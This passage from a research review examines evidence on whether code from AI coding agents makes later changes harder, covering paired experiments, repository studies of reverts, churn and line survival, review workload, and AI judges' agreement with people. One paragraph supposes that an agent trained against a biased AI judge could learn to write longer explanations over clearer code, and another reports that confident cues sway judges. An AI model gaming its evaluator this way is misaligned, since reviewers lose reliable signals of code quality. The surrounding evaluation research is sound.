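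CodeThread also makes agents rewrite functions involved in the later task. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier changes, and only 122 change a file that an earlier developer patch had also changed. If agent code makes later work harder, CodeThread is more likely than SWE-Maintain to detect it.

SWE-Maintain's result is also less precise than the abstract suggests. Pan and colleagues say it rules out a disadvantage larger than half a point, but that limit applies only to the stricter measure, which also requires the earlier tests to pass. On the new task alone, a loss of 3.8 points is still possible. CodeThread's loss of about 5 points also has a margin of error, which the paper doesn't report, so the two estimates may not be far apart.

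The 647 pairs that passed earlier tests also come from easier tasks. When agents started from the developers' code, they passed all tests in 54.3% of these pairs, compared with 23.7% of the others. Each pair is a fair comparison because both attempts are at the same task, but this group can't show whether correct agent code would cause trouble on harder tasks, since most of those dropped out.

Together, the two studies suggest that agents perform a few percentage points worse when they build on agent-written code than on human-written code. The best-supported cause is faulty behaviour in the code they inherit. Poor structure could also contribute, but neither study has shown that it does.

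### Does this mean teams can stop reviewing structure?

Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every change an agent makes. They say these tests protect later work well enough that teams don't need to check agents' code for poor style or a gradual loss of structure. The advice about tests is sound, but the study was too short and its projects too small to justify dropping structural review.

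Half of the repositories had fewer than 1,744 lines, and the average SWE-bench repository is about 250 times that size. A current model can read a 1,744-line program all at once, so it hardly needs an architecture that lets it work on one part without reading the rest. The agent had made at most two changes of its own before the last task, and the developers' versions of those changes were typically about 17 lines long. In the telephone switching system that Eick and colleagues studied, the separation between groups of modules disappeared over eight years. Three small tasks can't show whether agents cause or speed up such a decline.

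Pan and colleagues also looked for structural warning signs in the 619 pairs with sound starting code. None of the six properties they measured, such as extra lines and the number of dependent files, predicted the cases where an agent failed only when building on its own code. But there were just 36 such failures, and the estimates are very imprecise. For cognitive complexity, the odds ratio for a typical increase could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 5, so more complex code could make these failures either less or more likely.

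The structure of the earlier code may matter. Among tasks the agent could not solve when starting from the developers' code, it was more likely to succeed when starting from its own if its earlier change had been simpler than the developers' version. Its odds of success were also twice as high, and its token use 14% lower, when its earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed. These analyses were exploratory and rest on only 53 successes.

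Pass rates may also fail to reveal structural harm, because an agent can work harder and still finish the task. On the 325 tasks that agents solved from both starting points, they used about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Trivedi found somewhat larger token savings on cleaner code, but that experiment had only 33 tasks and does not show whether such savings add up over years of changes.

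Finally, the advice assumes that a team's tests are as thorough as the study's hidden tests. The agents' changes failed those tests often enough that two-thirds of the later tasks started from faulty code. A real team has only the tests it has written, and a reviewer who asks, for example, why a function no longer stores its heartbeat may be the only check on faults those tests miss. A team with a large codebase could also run the same paired comparison on its own history before deciding how much to review.

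### When people extend the code

Both experiments measured how well agents could extend the code, so they don't show how hard it is for people to extend it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Borg works for CodeScene, whose Code Health metric the study used, but the researchers registered their design in advance.

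In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application of about 2,500 lines for finding recipes. The researchers kept solutions that passed the acceptance tests, 39 by developers who used AI assistants and 37 by developers who didn't. In the second phase, 75 new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution without using AI. Many of them had to change the same search function as the developers before them, so the study directly tested how easily one person can extend another's code.

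| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted starting code (40 developers) | Unassisted starting code (35 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average Code Health | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Developers who started from AI-assisted code finished 37 minutes sooner at the median, but the confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. About half of the participants took breaks, and the researchers mostly had to rely on those participants' estimates of how long they had worked.

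The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The result is good evidence against a very large penalty but weak evidence that there is none.

Some structural differences did appear. An already complex function got worse in 22 of the 40 solutions built on AI-assisted code, compared with 11 of the 35 built on unassisted code. The second developer often added another branch to the search function, like the new condition in the price function described earlier. But 9 of the 35 developers who started from unassisted code introduced functions that pass around too many simple values, compared with 3 of the 40 who started from AI-assisted code. The researchers compared many kinds of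 code smell, so some of these differences could be chance.

In the first phase, the researchers assigned AI assistants to people who already liked working with them, rather than at random. This group also included more Java beginners. The experiment therefore compared code from two somewhat different groups of developers, although part of the analysis adjusted for their experience.

The biggest limitation is the age of the tools. The developers worked in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the researchers did not see anyone hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who accepts suggestions and corrects them as they appear may leave much better code than an agent whose work nobody reads closely. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2026) report results from the same experiment in *Empirical Software Engineering*, so their paper is not a replication.

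No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether people find code written by today's agents harder to extend than human-written code. Patel and colleagues considered adding this comparison to CodeThread, but it would have required recruiting many developers.

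## What do the records of working repositories show?

Most studies of real repositories find that developers change merged agent code about as often as human code, but they disagree about whether agent code needs more bug fixes. Projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, became more complex. These studies cover far more changes than the controlled experiments, but nobody assigned the work at random, and few studies followed the code for more than a year.

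### Reverts, churn and survival

A repository's history contains every later edit, so researchers can follow a merged change without running an experiment. They mostly use three measures:

- **Revert rate:** the share of merged PRs that developers later undo.
- **Churn:** how much editing code gets soon after someone writes it.
- **Survival:** how long a line lasts before someone changes or deletes it.

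All three can mislead. In the earlier rounding example, a developer updated `round_price` but not its duplicate, `to_cents`, so a survival study would count the forgotten copy as the more durable code.

### Five agents over 90 days

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 37,623 PRs from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' PRs on GitHub. The PRs date from December 2024 to July 2025, and 33,596 came from five agents and 4,027 from people. For each merged PR, Kraishan collected every commit over the next 90 days to the file the PR had changed most, and counted a commit as a revert if its message read like one.

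| Author | Merged PRs | Reverted | Odds ratio against people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Only Codex and Devin differ significantly from people, and they differ in opposite directions. This may be partly because of how developers use them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) point out in *Will It Survive?* that a developer reviews Codex's work before opening a PR, while Devin opens its own. A bad attempt by Codex may therefore never become a PR.

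The human sample also doesn't closely match the agents' PRs. It comes from 810 repositories, while the agents' PRs come from 2,807. Only 9,750 of the agents' PRs share a repository with the human ones, so thousands of the Codex PRs in the table must come from other projects, where developers might rarely revert anything. The paper also doesn't describe any check that a revert undid the PR in question rather than another change to the same file, so PRs to frequently changed files may look worse than they were.

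Kraishan measured follow-up work relative to the size of the PR:

churn = 100 × follow-up commits to the most-changed file ÷ lines the PR changed

No agent had higher churn than people, and Claude Code had the lowest, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for people. But the median Claude Code PR changed 495 lines and the median human PR changed 52. With three follow-up commits each, PRs of those sizes would have churn of 0.6 and 5.8, so size alone could explain nearly the whole gap. Before the division by size, Claude Code's advantage over people was negligible. It is fair to conclude that agents' PRs didn't need more follow-up work per changed line, but this measure favors long PRs.

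### How long do agent-written lines last?

GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring software development, helped spread the idea that AI-written code is disposable. It reported that the share of lines developers reverted or updated within two weeks rose as AI assistants became more common. The figure comes from a vendor and combines AI-written and human-written lines, and the data end in 2023, before most of today's coding agents existed.

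Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on agents' code. For at least five months, they followed the lines that 2,794 merged PRs had added to 215 AIDev repositories, and compared agent and human lines within the same repository. Their main result is a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which developers change agent lines divided by the rate for human lines of the same age. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer.

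The ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) when every PR had the same weight, but the difference was not statistically significant when every line had the same weight. The two weightings can give very different results. Suppose nine PRs add 10 lines each that nobody ever changes, and a tenth adds 910 lines that someone reformats a week later. Developers have then changed 91% of the lines but the code of only 10% of the PRs.

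Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear overall difference between agent and human lines either, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45). But for corrective changes alone (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of 13 lines per thousand. People made more than half of those fixes to agent code.

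This is the best evidence from repositories that agent code causes extra repair work, but it depends on how Xia and Miller classified commits. They used file types and keywords in commit messages, and a language model for unclear cases. One of them labelled 100 commits by hand and agreed with the classifier almost perfectly. But when Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the analysis on their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the result changed with the classifier.

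Their keyword rules scored only 0.38 for agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while three language models scored 0.69 to 0.72. Keyword rules can also make agent code look different by accident. In the earlier paper, Rahman and colleagues describe a search for "auth" that also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that coding agents often add to their commits.

The later paper tests nine such measurement choices in 88 combinations. For Devin's code, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that developers changed it sooner than human code, but these analyses treated every line as independent. That is a poor assumption, because one commit that reformats a folder can change thousands of lines at once. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than when they randomly shuffled the labels. For the other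 agents' code, mostly Copilot's, the measurement choices changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction.

### Does corrective work build up?

Xia and Miller also looked for a cumulative effect, which is closer to the question of slow decline. For each project and month, they compared the share of the code that agents had written with the share of the following month's commits that were corrective. When the agents' share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit was corrective were about 8% higher overall and about 9% higher among commits by people.

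Slow decline might produce this pattern, but other things could too. Agents became more common during the year, and the controls that Xia and Miller list don't include calendar time. If projects moved from building features to fixing bugs over the same months, agent use and bug fixing would rise together even if agents didn't cause the shift.

The effect of agents' code on maintenance varied greatly between projects. It was about 6% worse for every 10 percentage point increase in the share of PRs that developers merged without review. But six project characteristics, including this share, together explained only 6% of the variation.

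*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with 2,275 merged human PRs from popular Python repositories, taking equal numbers of each from the same project and period. The agent PRs introduced defects about as often as the human PRs or less often, and most of the differences were not significant.

They also divided the time between each project's first and last agent PR into quarters. The estimated chance that maintainers would merge an agent's PR was 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, with no significant differences. If agents had quickly made these projects harder to extend, one might expect the merge rate to fall. But the tasks and the maintainers' standards could have changed, so a steady rate is only weak evidence that the code stayed easy to extend.

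### Quality problems that stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counts the problems that agents leave behind. It covers about 302,600 commits with an AI tool's label, in 6,299 repositories. The researchers ran static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, on each changed file before and after the commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues introduced, 89% were code smells. The commits introduced 432,748 smells and fixed slightly more, 439,817. But they introduced about three security issues for every two they fixed.

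Liu and colleagues then checked which issues were still present in the latest version of each repository:

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

Older issues survive nearly as often as newer ones, whereas steady cleanup would make them survive less often. Developers may remove most issues within weeks and leave the rest alone, although the older commits also come from different tools and projects. In one of the faster fixes, Copilot had replaced a number in Intel's librealsense with a named constant that it never defined, and a maintainer corrected the error three weeks later.

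The study has no human comparison, so it is hard to say whether 22.7% is a lot. Liu and colleagues left one out because unlabelled AI use would make it unreliable. The figure is also approximate. In a manual check, 86% of the reported issues were real, and in 85% of cases the program was right about whether an issue had survived. An issue in a deleted file counts as resolved, even if nobody meant to fix it. As the experiments on code smells showed, many of these issues may also add little to later work.

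*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube to examine 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests (PRs) by agents in Python projects. About 16% of the PRs added new issues. The rate ranged from 13.2% for Codex to 53.3% for Claude Code, but Claude Code had only 15 PRs. A single Cursor PR accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. When issues were counted per changed line, the agents no longer differed significantly.

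Nearly half of the 48 bugs SonarQube reported were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which usually fail as soon as the line runs. This study has no human baseline either, so it can't show whether people's bug fixes add fewer problems.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

Studies of single PRs can't show what happens to a whole project. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

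effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the number of code warnings rises from 200 to 300 in a project that adopts an AI coding agent, and from 200 to 230 in similar projects that don't. The estimated effect of adoption is 100 − 30 = 70 warnings. Subtracting each project's starting level removes lasting differences between projects, and subtracting the change in the similar projects removes whatever affected all of them, such as a quiet holiday month.

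The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Cursor the adopters would have changed in the same way as the others. A team that adopts Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature breaks this assumption, since some of the new complexity would have come anyway.

He and colleagues tried to make the assumption more plausible. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the repository and matched adopters with projects that used the same language and had a similar history of activity, including monthly trends over the previous six months. Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, the researchers predicted what each adopter would have done without it using only data from projects that weren't using it yet. The adopters and the matched projects had also followed similar trends before adoption.

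| Measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Density of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain in speed almost disappeared after the second. Warnings and complexity stayed higher. Both increases were larger in projects where the people who had edited Cursor's configuration files wrote at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor was the cause.

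The 41.6% refers to the total complexity of a codebase, which normally rises as the code grows. A second model, which tracked changes in codebase size more closely, estimated that Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and showed no significant effect on warnings. Much of the decline therefore seems to have come from adding code faster, and less from writing more complicated code.

In the second model, projects with more complexity and more warnings went on to add fewer lines. That fits the idea that technical debt slows a project down, but the debt can't explain why the gain disappeared so quickly. He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They think many developers got frustrated with Cursor and used it less, which would also reduce the lines added without making the code harder to change.

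This result and Kraishan's can both be true, because a team's total repair work depends on how many lines it adds as well as how much repair each line needs. If a project adds 30% more lines and each line needs as much repair as before, a comparison of PRs finds no difference per line, but the team has 30% more repair work on new code.

A system can become more complex without its parts becoming entangled, and *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* found no evidence of such entanglement in Java projects.

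### More code, but not many more releases

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reports their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Technical debt could cause a gap like this, but so could slow review, larger releases or extra commits that add little. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow individual changes from the first commit to the release and record how long each stage takes. If agents' changes spent most of the extra time being repaired rather than waiting in a queue, that would suggest a problem with the code.

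### Why the records disagree

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly get repetitive, well-structured tasks, and that maintainers accept these more reliably than work that requires a lot of context. Code from such tasks should need fewer fixes whoever writes it. Maintainers also reject the worst attempts, which are therefore left out of these studies' data. In the Python projects, they merged about 85% of people's pull requests, but an estimated 43% of Devin's.

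Labels are unreliable in both groups. When Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent PRs, they found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67%, a person had made them all in 6%, and both had contributed in 22%. They couldn't tell for the rest. The human group probably contains AI-written code too, because developers can paste in a model's output without leaving a trace. Both kinds of error tend to make the groups look more alike than they are.

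A developer who dislikes a merged change may replace it instead of reverting it, with a commit message such as "simplify date parsing". Kraishan's revert rate doesn't count such rewrites. Survival studies do, but they also count every line that someone changes for an unrelated feature.

Ninety days is also too short to detect much structural decline, which took years to develop in the telephone switching system.

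The projects are also unusual. Most of these studies cover open-source repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, so they provide little evidence about private company code. The median project in He and colleagues' study was much less popular and had only three contributors. Xia and Miller excluded 17 extremely large projects, the ones most like the codebases this report is about, because their analysis couldn't handle them.

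The agents in these studies are also old. Kraishan, Cynthia and colleagues, and both papers by Rahman and colleagues used pull requests from the AIDev dataset, none later than August 2025. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used AIDev to choose their projects and collected pull requests until November 2025. Because the data in these five papers overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate samples. Most of the projects in the Cursor study adopted Cursor before March 2025, and its agent mode became the default only in February 2025.

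Better comparisons could settle most of these disagreements:

| Open question | Comparison that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does agent code need more bug fixes, as Xia and Miller found, or not, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found? | Apply both methods to the same merged PRs, and have people who don't know who wrote the code decide whether each later change fixed a fault in it |
| Do agent lines last longer, as Rahman and colleagues found in only one of their weightings? | Choose the weighting and the other measurement rules in advance, then test them on PRs from newer agents |
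| Are the agents in Kraishan's study different, or only their tasks? | Assign issues at random to agents and people in the same projects, and keep track of the rejected attempts |
| Do AI-introduced issues last unusually long, at the rate Liu and colleagues report? | Run the same tools on human commits from before AI assistants were common, and follow them for equally long |
| Does an agent make a project harder to change, as He and colleagues' results suggest? | Give similar teams access at randomly chosen dates, and compare how many hours similar changes take before and after |

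Only the last of these comparisons would directly measure how much developer time later changes take. Most repositories don't record hours, but a company that tracks its developers' time could run this comparison on its own code, including any large private systems that the public studies leave out.

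## Can human reviewers or AI judges see the decline?

Human reviewers find many problems that would make code harder to change later. But they look at one change at a time, and agents now produce changes faster than people can read them. AI judges can read every change. Their verdicts match people's fairly well on explicit rules, but much less well on which code is better or ready to merge.

### What a reviewer sees

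A reviewer usually reads only the diff, meaning the changed lines and a few unchanged ones around them. The diff for the Norwegian sales tax is two correct lines in the function `price`. It doesn't show how many conditions the function had a year ago or how many more are likely to follow.

The diff for `to_cents` shows a short, tidy function. The existing function `round_price` is in another folder, so the reviewer has to remember that it exists. Someone who has worked on the project for years might remember, but a newcomer probably won't.

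Many losses are also too small to notice one at a time. If each of 300 merged changes adds 20 seconds to the time the average later change takes, together they add 100 minutes.

Neat code can make decline harder to see, because a small, well-formatted diff is easy to approve whatever its effect on the codebase's structure. Chen and colleagues found that, on the tasks the models solved, the models' code followed surface conventions, such as naming and line length, better than the developers' code did. The models' code also changed fewer lines, but it scored lower on the Maintainability Index, which is a weak measure.

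### What reviewers find

Even so, reviewers spend much of their effort on how hard the code will be to change later. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) analysed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. The company's three products were 8 to 15 years old, and each had more than a million lines of C and C++. Developers tested their features before each review and gave the reviewers every new or modified line.

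The researchers separated functional defects, which may make the software fail, from evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or change, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. With false alarms excluded, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'. Many were more than cosmetic. At the company, 55% of them concerned structure, about a third documentation (including names), and roughly 10% layout.

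Some of the structural defects needed a different solution, such as using an existing function instead of writing a new one. `to_cents` is a defect of this kind. Mäntylä and Lassenius note that a reviewer must know the development environment well to find these defects, but can often spot badly organised code from the changed lines alone.

*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar ratio, 75:25, in over 1,400 changes to reviewed code from two projects. But these ratios leave out the problems that reviewers missed. Testing before review had also removed some functional defects, which raises the share of other problems.

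Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that each compared two systems with the same functions but different structures. Changes and bug fixes took 28–36% longer in the worse-structured system, so fixing structural defects could save a lot of time if developers will keep changing the software for many years.

Bacchelli and Bird found that code reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than developers expected, and that they also spread knowledge and kept teams aware of each other's work. Since the effort a change takes depends on who makes it, a review can make future changes easier even if it leaves the code as it was. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites research in which components with a higher share of reviewed changes needed less fixing after release, although careful teams may both review more and write better code.

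### When code arrives faster than people can read it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged PRs per engineer with AI. Hao He also led the Cursor study described earlier.

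| Measure | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly PRs per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| PRs with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| PRs with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

PRs per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but the study's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at about 1.5 times. Total PRs grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many PRs to review.

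For every 100 PRs the company had before, it had about 310 at the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99, and the number without a written human comment rose from about 61 to 245. People also commented on more PRs than before, about 65 compared with 39, but they couldn't keep up with the increase in PRs.

Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat, with the merge rate falling from 91% to 85% and the share of PRs reverting earlier work falling slightly. If agents had been merging large amounts of visibly broken code, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues therefore reasonably treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they say they can't rule out some decline.

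Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate can detect slow decline. The merge rate depends on the reviewers' standards, so a team that approves changes without reading them will have a high one. Developers revert a change when they notice a fault and would rather undo the change than fix it. Nobody would revert `to_cents`, because it works. The revert rate also doesn't show whether an AI or a person wrote the reverted change.

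Bug-fix PRs per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for features, but the data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was only about 12% and was not statistically significant. Older code may be harder for agents to change, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

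### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

Open-source projects also leave much of the review to AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests received no review. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers.

Within the same repositories, agents' PRs were slightly more likely than people's to receive a review (71% versus 65%), and a person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' PRs and 31% of people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's PRs. The remaining comments range from detailed criticism to "thanks", so the figures don't show how closely anyone read the code.

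Surveys disagree about whether people trust AI-written code too much. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they initially trusted AI-written PRs less than human ones. But in a New Relic survey reported in Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's, while production incidents increased. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and New Relic sells monitoring tools, so it benefits from the idea that review misses problems.

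### Setting up an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates code. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), its prompt usually contains a rubric, a list of criteria, and asks for a score or a yes-or-no verdict. A rubric for maintainability might ask:

1. Does the change repeat logic that already exists in the repository?
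2. Does it use another module's internal data?
3. Does it follow the project's rules for handling errors?

An AI judge can score one patch at a time or choose the better of two (a pairwise choice). The 2025 survey *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* also describes a system that combines several methods, including writing tests.

The judge's access to the code matters as much as the rubric. A judge needs to see more than the diff to answer the first question about `to_cents`. With access to the whole repository, it could search for other code that uses `ROUND_HALF_UP` and find `round_price`.

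To check an AI judge, researchers have people evaluate the same items and compare the verdicts. People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the human raters all agreed on only 81 of 115 patches before discussing them. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), developers' ratings of the readability and maintainability of refactored code showed only fair to moderate agreement.

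### Cohen's kappa

Two judges can agree often by luck, especially if both accept most changes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a maintainer and an AI judge each evaluate the same 100 PRs:

| | AI judge accepts | AI judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer accepts | 40 | 15 |
| Maintainer rejects | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 PRs. Each accepts 55%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of PRs and both would reject 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50.5%:

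κ = (0.70 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) uses a convention in which 0.2 to 0.4 is fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. By that convention, the 70% agreement here is only fair.

Kappa also exposes a judge that approves everything. If the maintainer accepts 90 of 100 PRs and the judge accepts all 100, they agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

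### Where AI review is useful

AI judges do best when the question is specific. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, an AI judge decided whether each submission broke explicit requirements and matched the human verdict 85.2% of the time (kappa 0.71). Its scores for qualities such as readability and organisation also correlated strongly with human ratings. This is the most encouraging result here for judging structure, although readable code can still be hard to change.

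*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) had a model classify and rate 100 review comments. The model's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for relevance and 0.64 for clarity. A team could use such a judge to filter out unhelpful comments before developers read them.

AI judges can also be usefully cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a judge decided whether a solution to conflicting edits matched the developers' own. On 292 solutions that people had labelled, it accepted 64.6% of those that people had accepted and none that they had rejected. A team could trust its approvals on similar cases and send the rest to a person. However, the judge also accepted four of five solutions that failed an automatic structural check, so ordinary tools should handle whatever they can check exactly.

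In real projects, AI reviewers contribute many small improvements. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of AI comments concerned defects or code improvements, and AI reviewers often pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix in the same comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions, compared with 56.5% of suggestions from people. AI review may still be worthwhile if developers can quickly dismiss the suggestions they don't adopt. Automation can also help developers respond to reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a report that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments.

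Simpler models can help people decide where to look. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used features such as file types and patch size to predict which of 33,707 agent PRs would need the most review effort. Maintainers who looked at only the highest-ranked 20% would catch 69% of those PRs. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) likewise recommends its models for setting priorities, but not for accepting or rejecting PRs automatically. A ranking based on patch size would probably put `to_cents` near the bottom.

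### Where AI judges differ from people

Judges do much worse at predicting whether maintainers will accept code that already works. *MathlibPR* (2026) tested this on Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every proof. If the code builds, its proofs are valid, and the remaining question is largely whether it suits the library. None of the models or agents, even those with access to the repository, could reliably tell versions that were ready to merge from versions that weren't.

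Merge decisions are an imperfect standard, though. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of whether a PR was merged, for both agents and people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 agent PRs and concluded that outcomes alone can't measure an agent's performance, partly because some rejections result from workflow constraints. Even a perfect judge of code would therefore mispredict some merge decisions. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reduced the problem by hiding each PR's author from the maintainers.

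*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 AI judges could predict which of two pieces of model output a developer had chosen. Each judge predicted each choice twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time. This table counts only the cases where a judge picked the same option both times. The last column shows how often the majority of a group of human annotators matched the developer's choice.

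| Task | Best AI judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Editing code on request | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Answering in a chat | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. The human figures come from only 30 examples per task, so the small gap for chat could easily be chance. Many judges also changed their choice when the order of the options changed. Including those cases lowers the score of Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge of code completion, from 68.1% to 55.6%.

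In chat, the judges favoured longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. For edits, the judges undervalued clear, explicit code. An agent trained against such a judge might learn to write longer explanations instead of clearer code. But these were initial preferences between short pieces of code, and someone who has to maintain the result for years may choose differently.

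Wording can also change an AI judge's verdict on the same code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of solutions, one better than the other, and added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or a hint that one solution was a refined version. Several cues made judges more likely to choose the solution the cue favoured, whether or not it was better. A distracting cue cut one GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Agents often describe their own PRs confidently, which might have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the options and varying the prompt to measure these biases.

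AI reviewers may even add to the complexity they are supposed to control. Zhong and colleagues found that code size and complexity rose more when developers adopted AI suggestions than when they adopted human ones. Some of the increase could be worthwhile, since putting in a missing check for bad input adds a decision to the code.

All these judges evaluated one item at a time, so they couldn't detect a trend any better than a human reviewer can. The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with people's opinions or decisions, not with the hours that later changes took.

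### Errors shared by the author and the judge

An AI judge may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. If neither the agent nor the judge applies Django's rule about `BlockingIOError`, both will treat catching every `OSError` as acceptable. The programs in Knight and Leveson's study tended to fail together even though they were written independently, and two copies of one model are even less independent.

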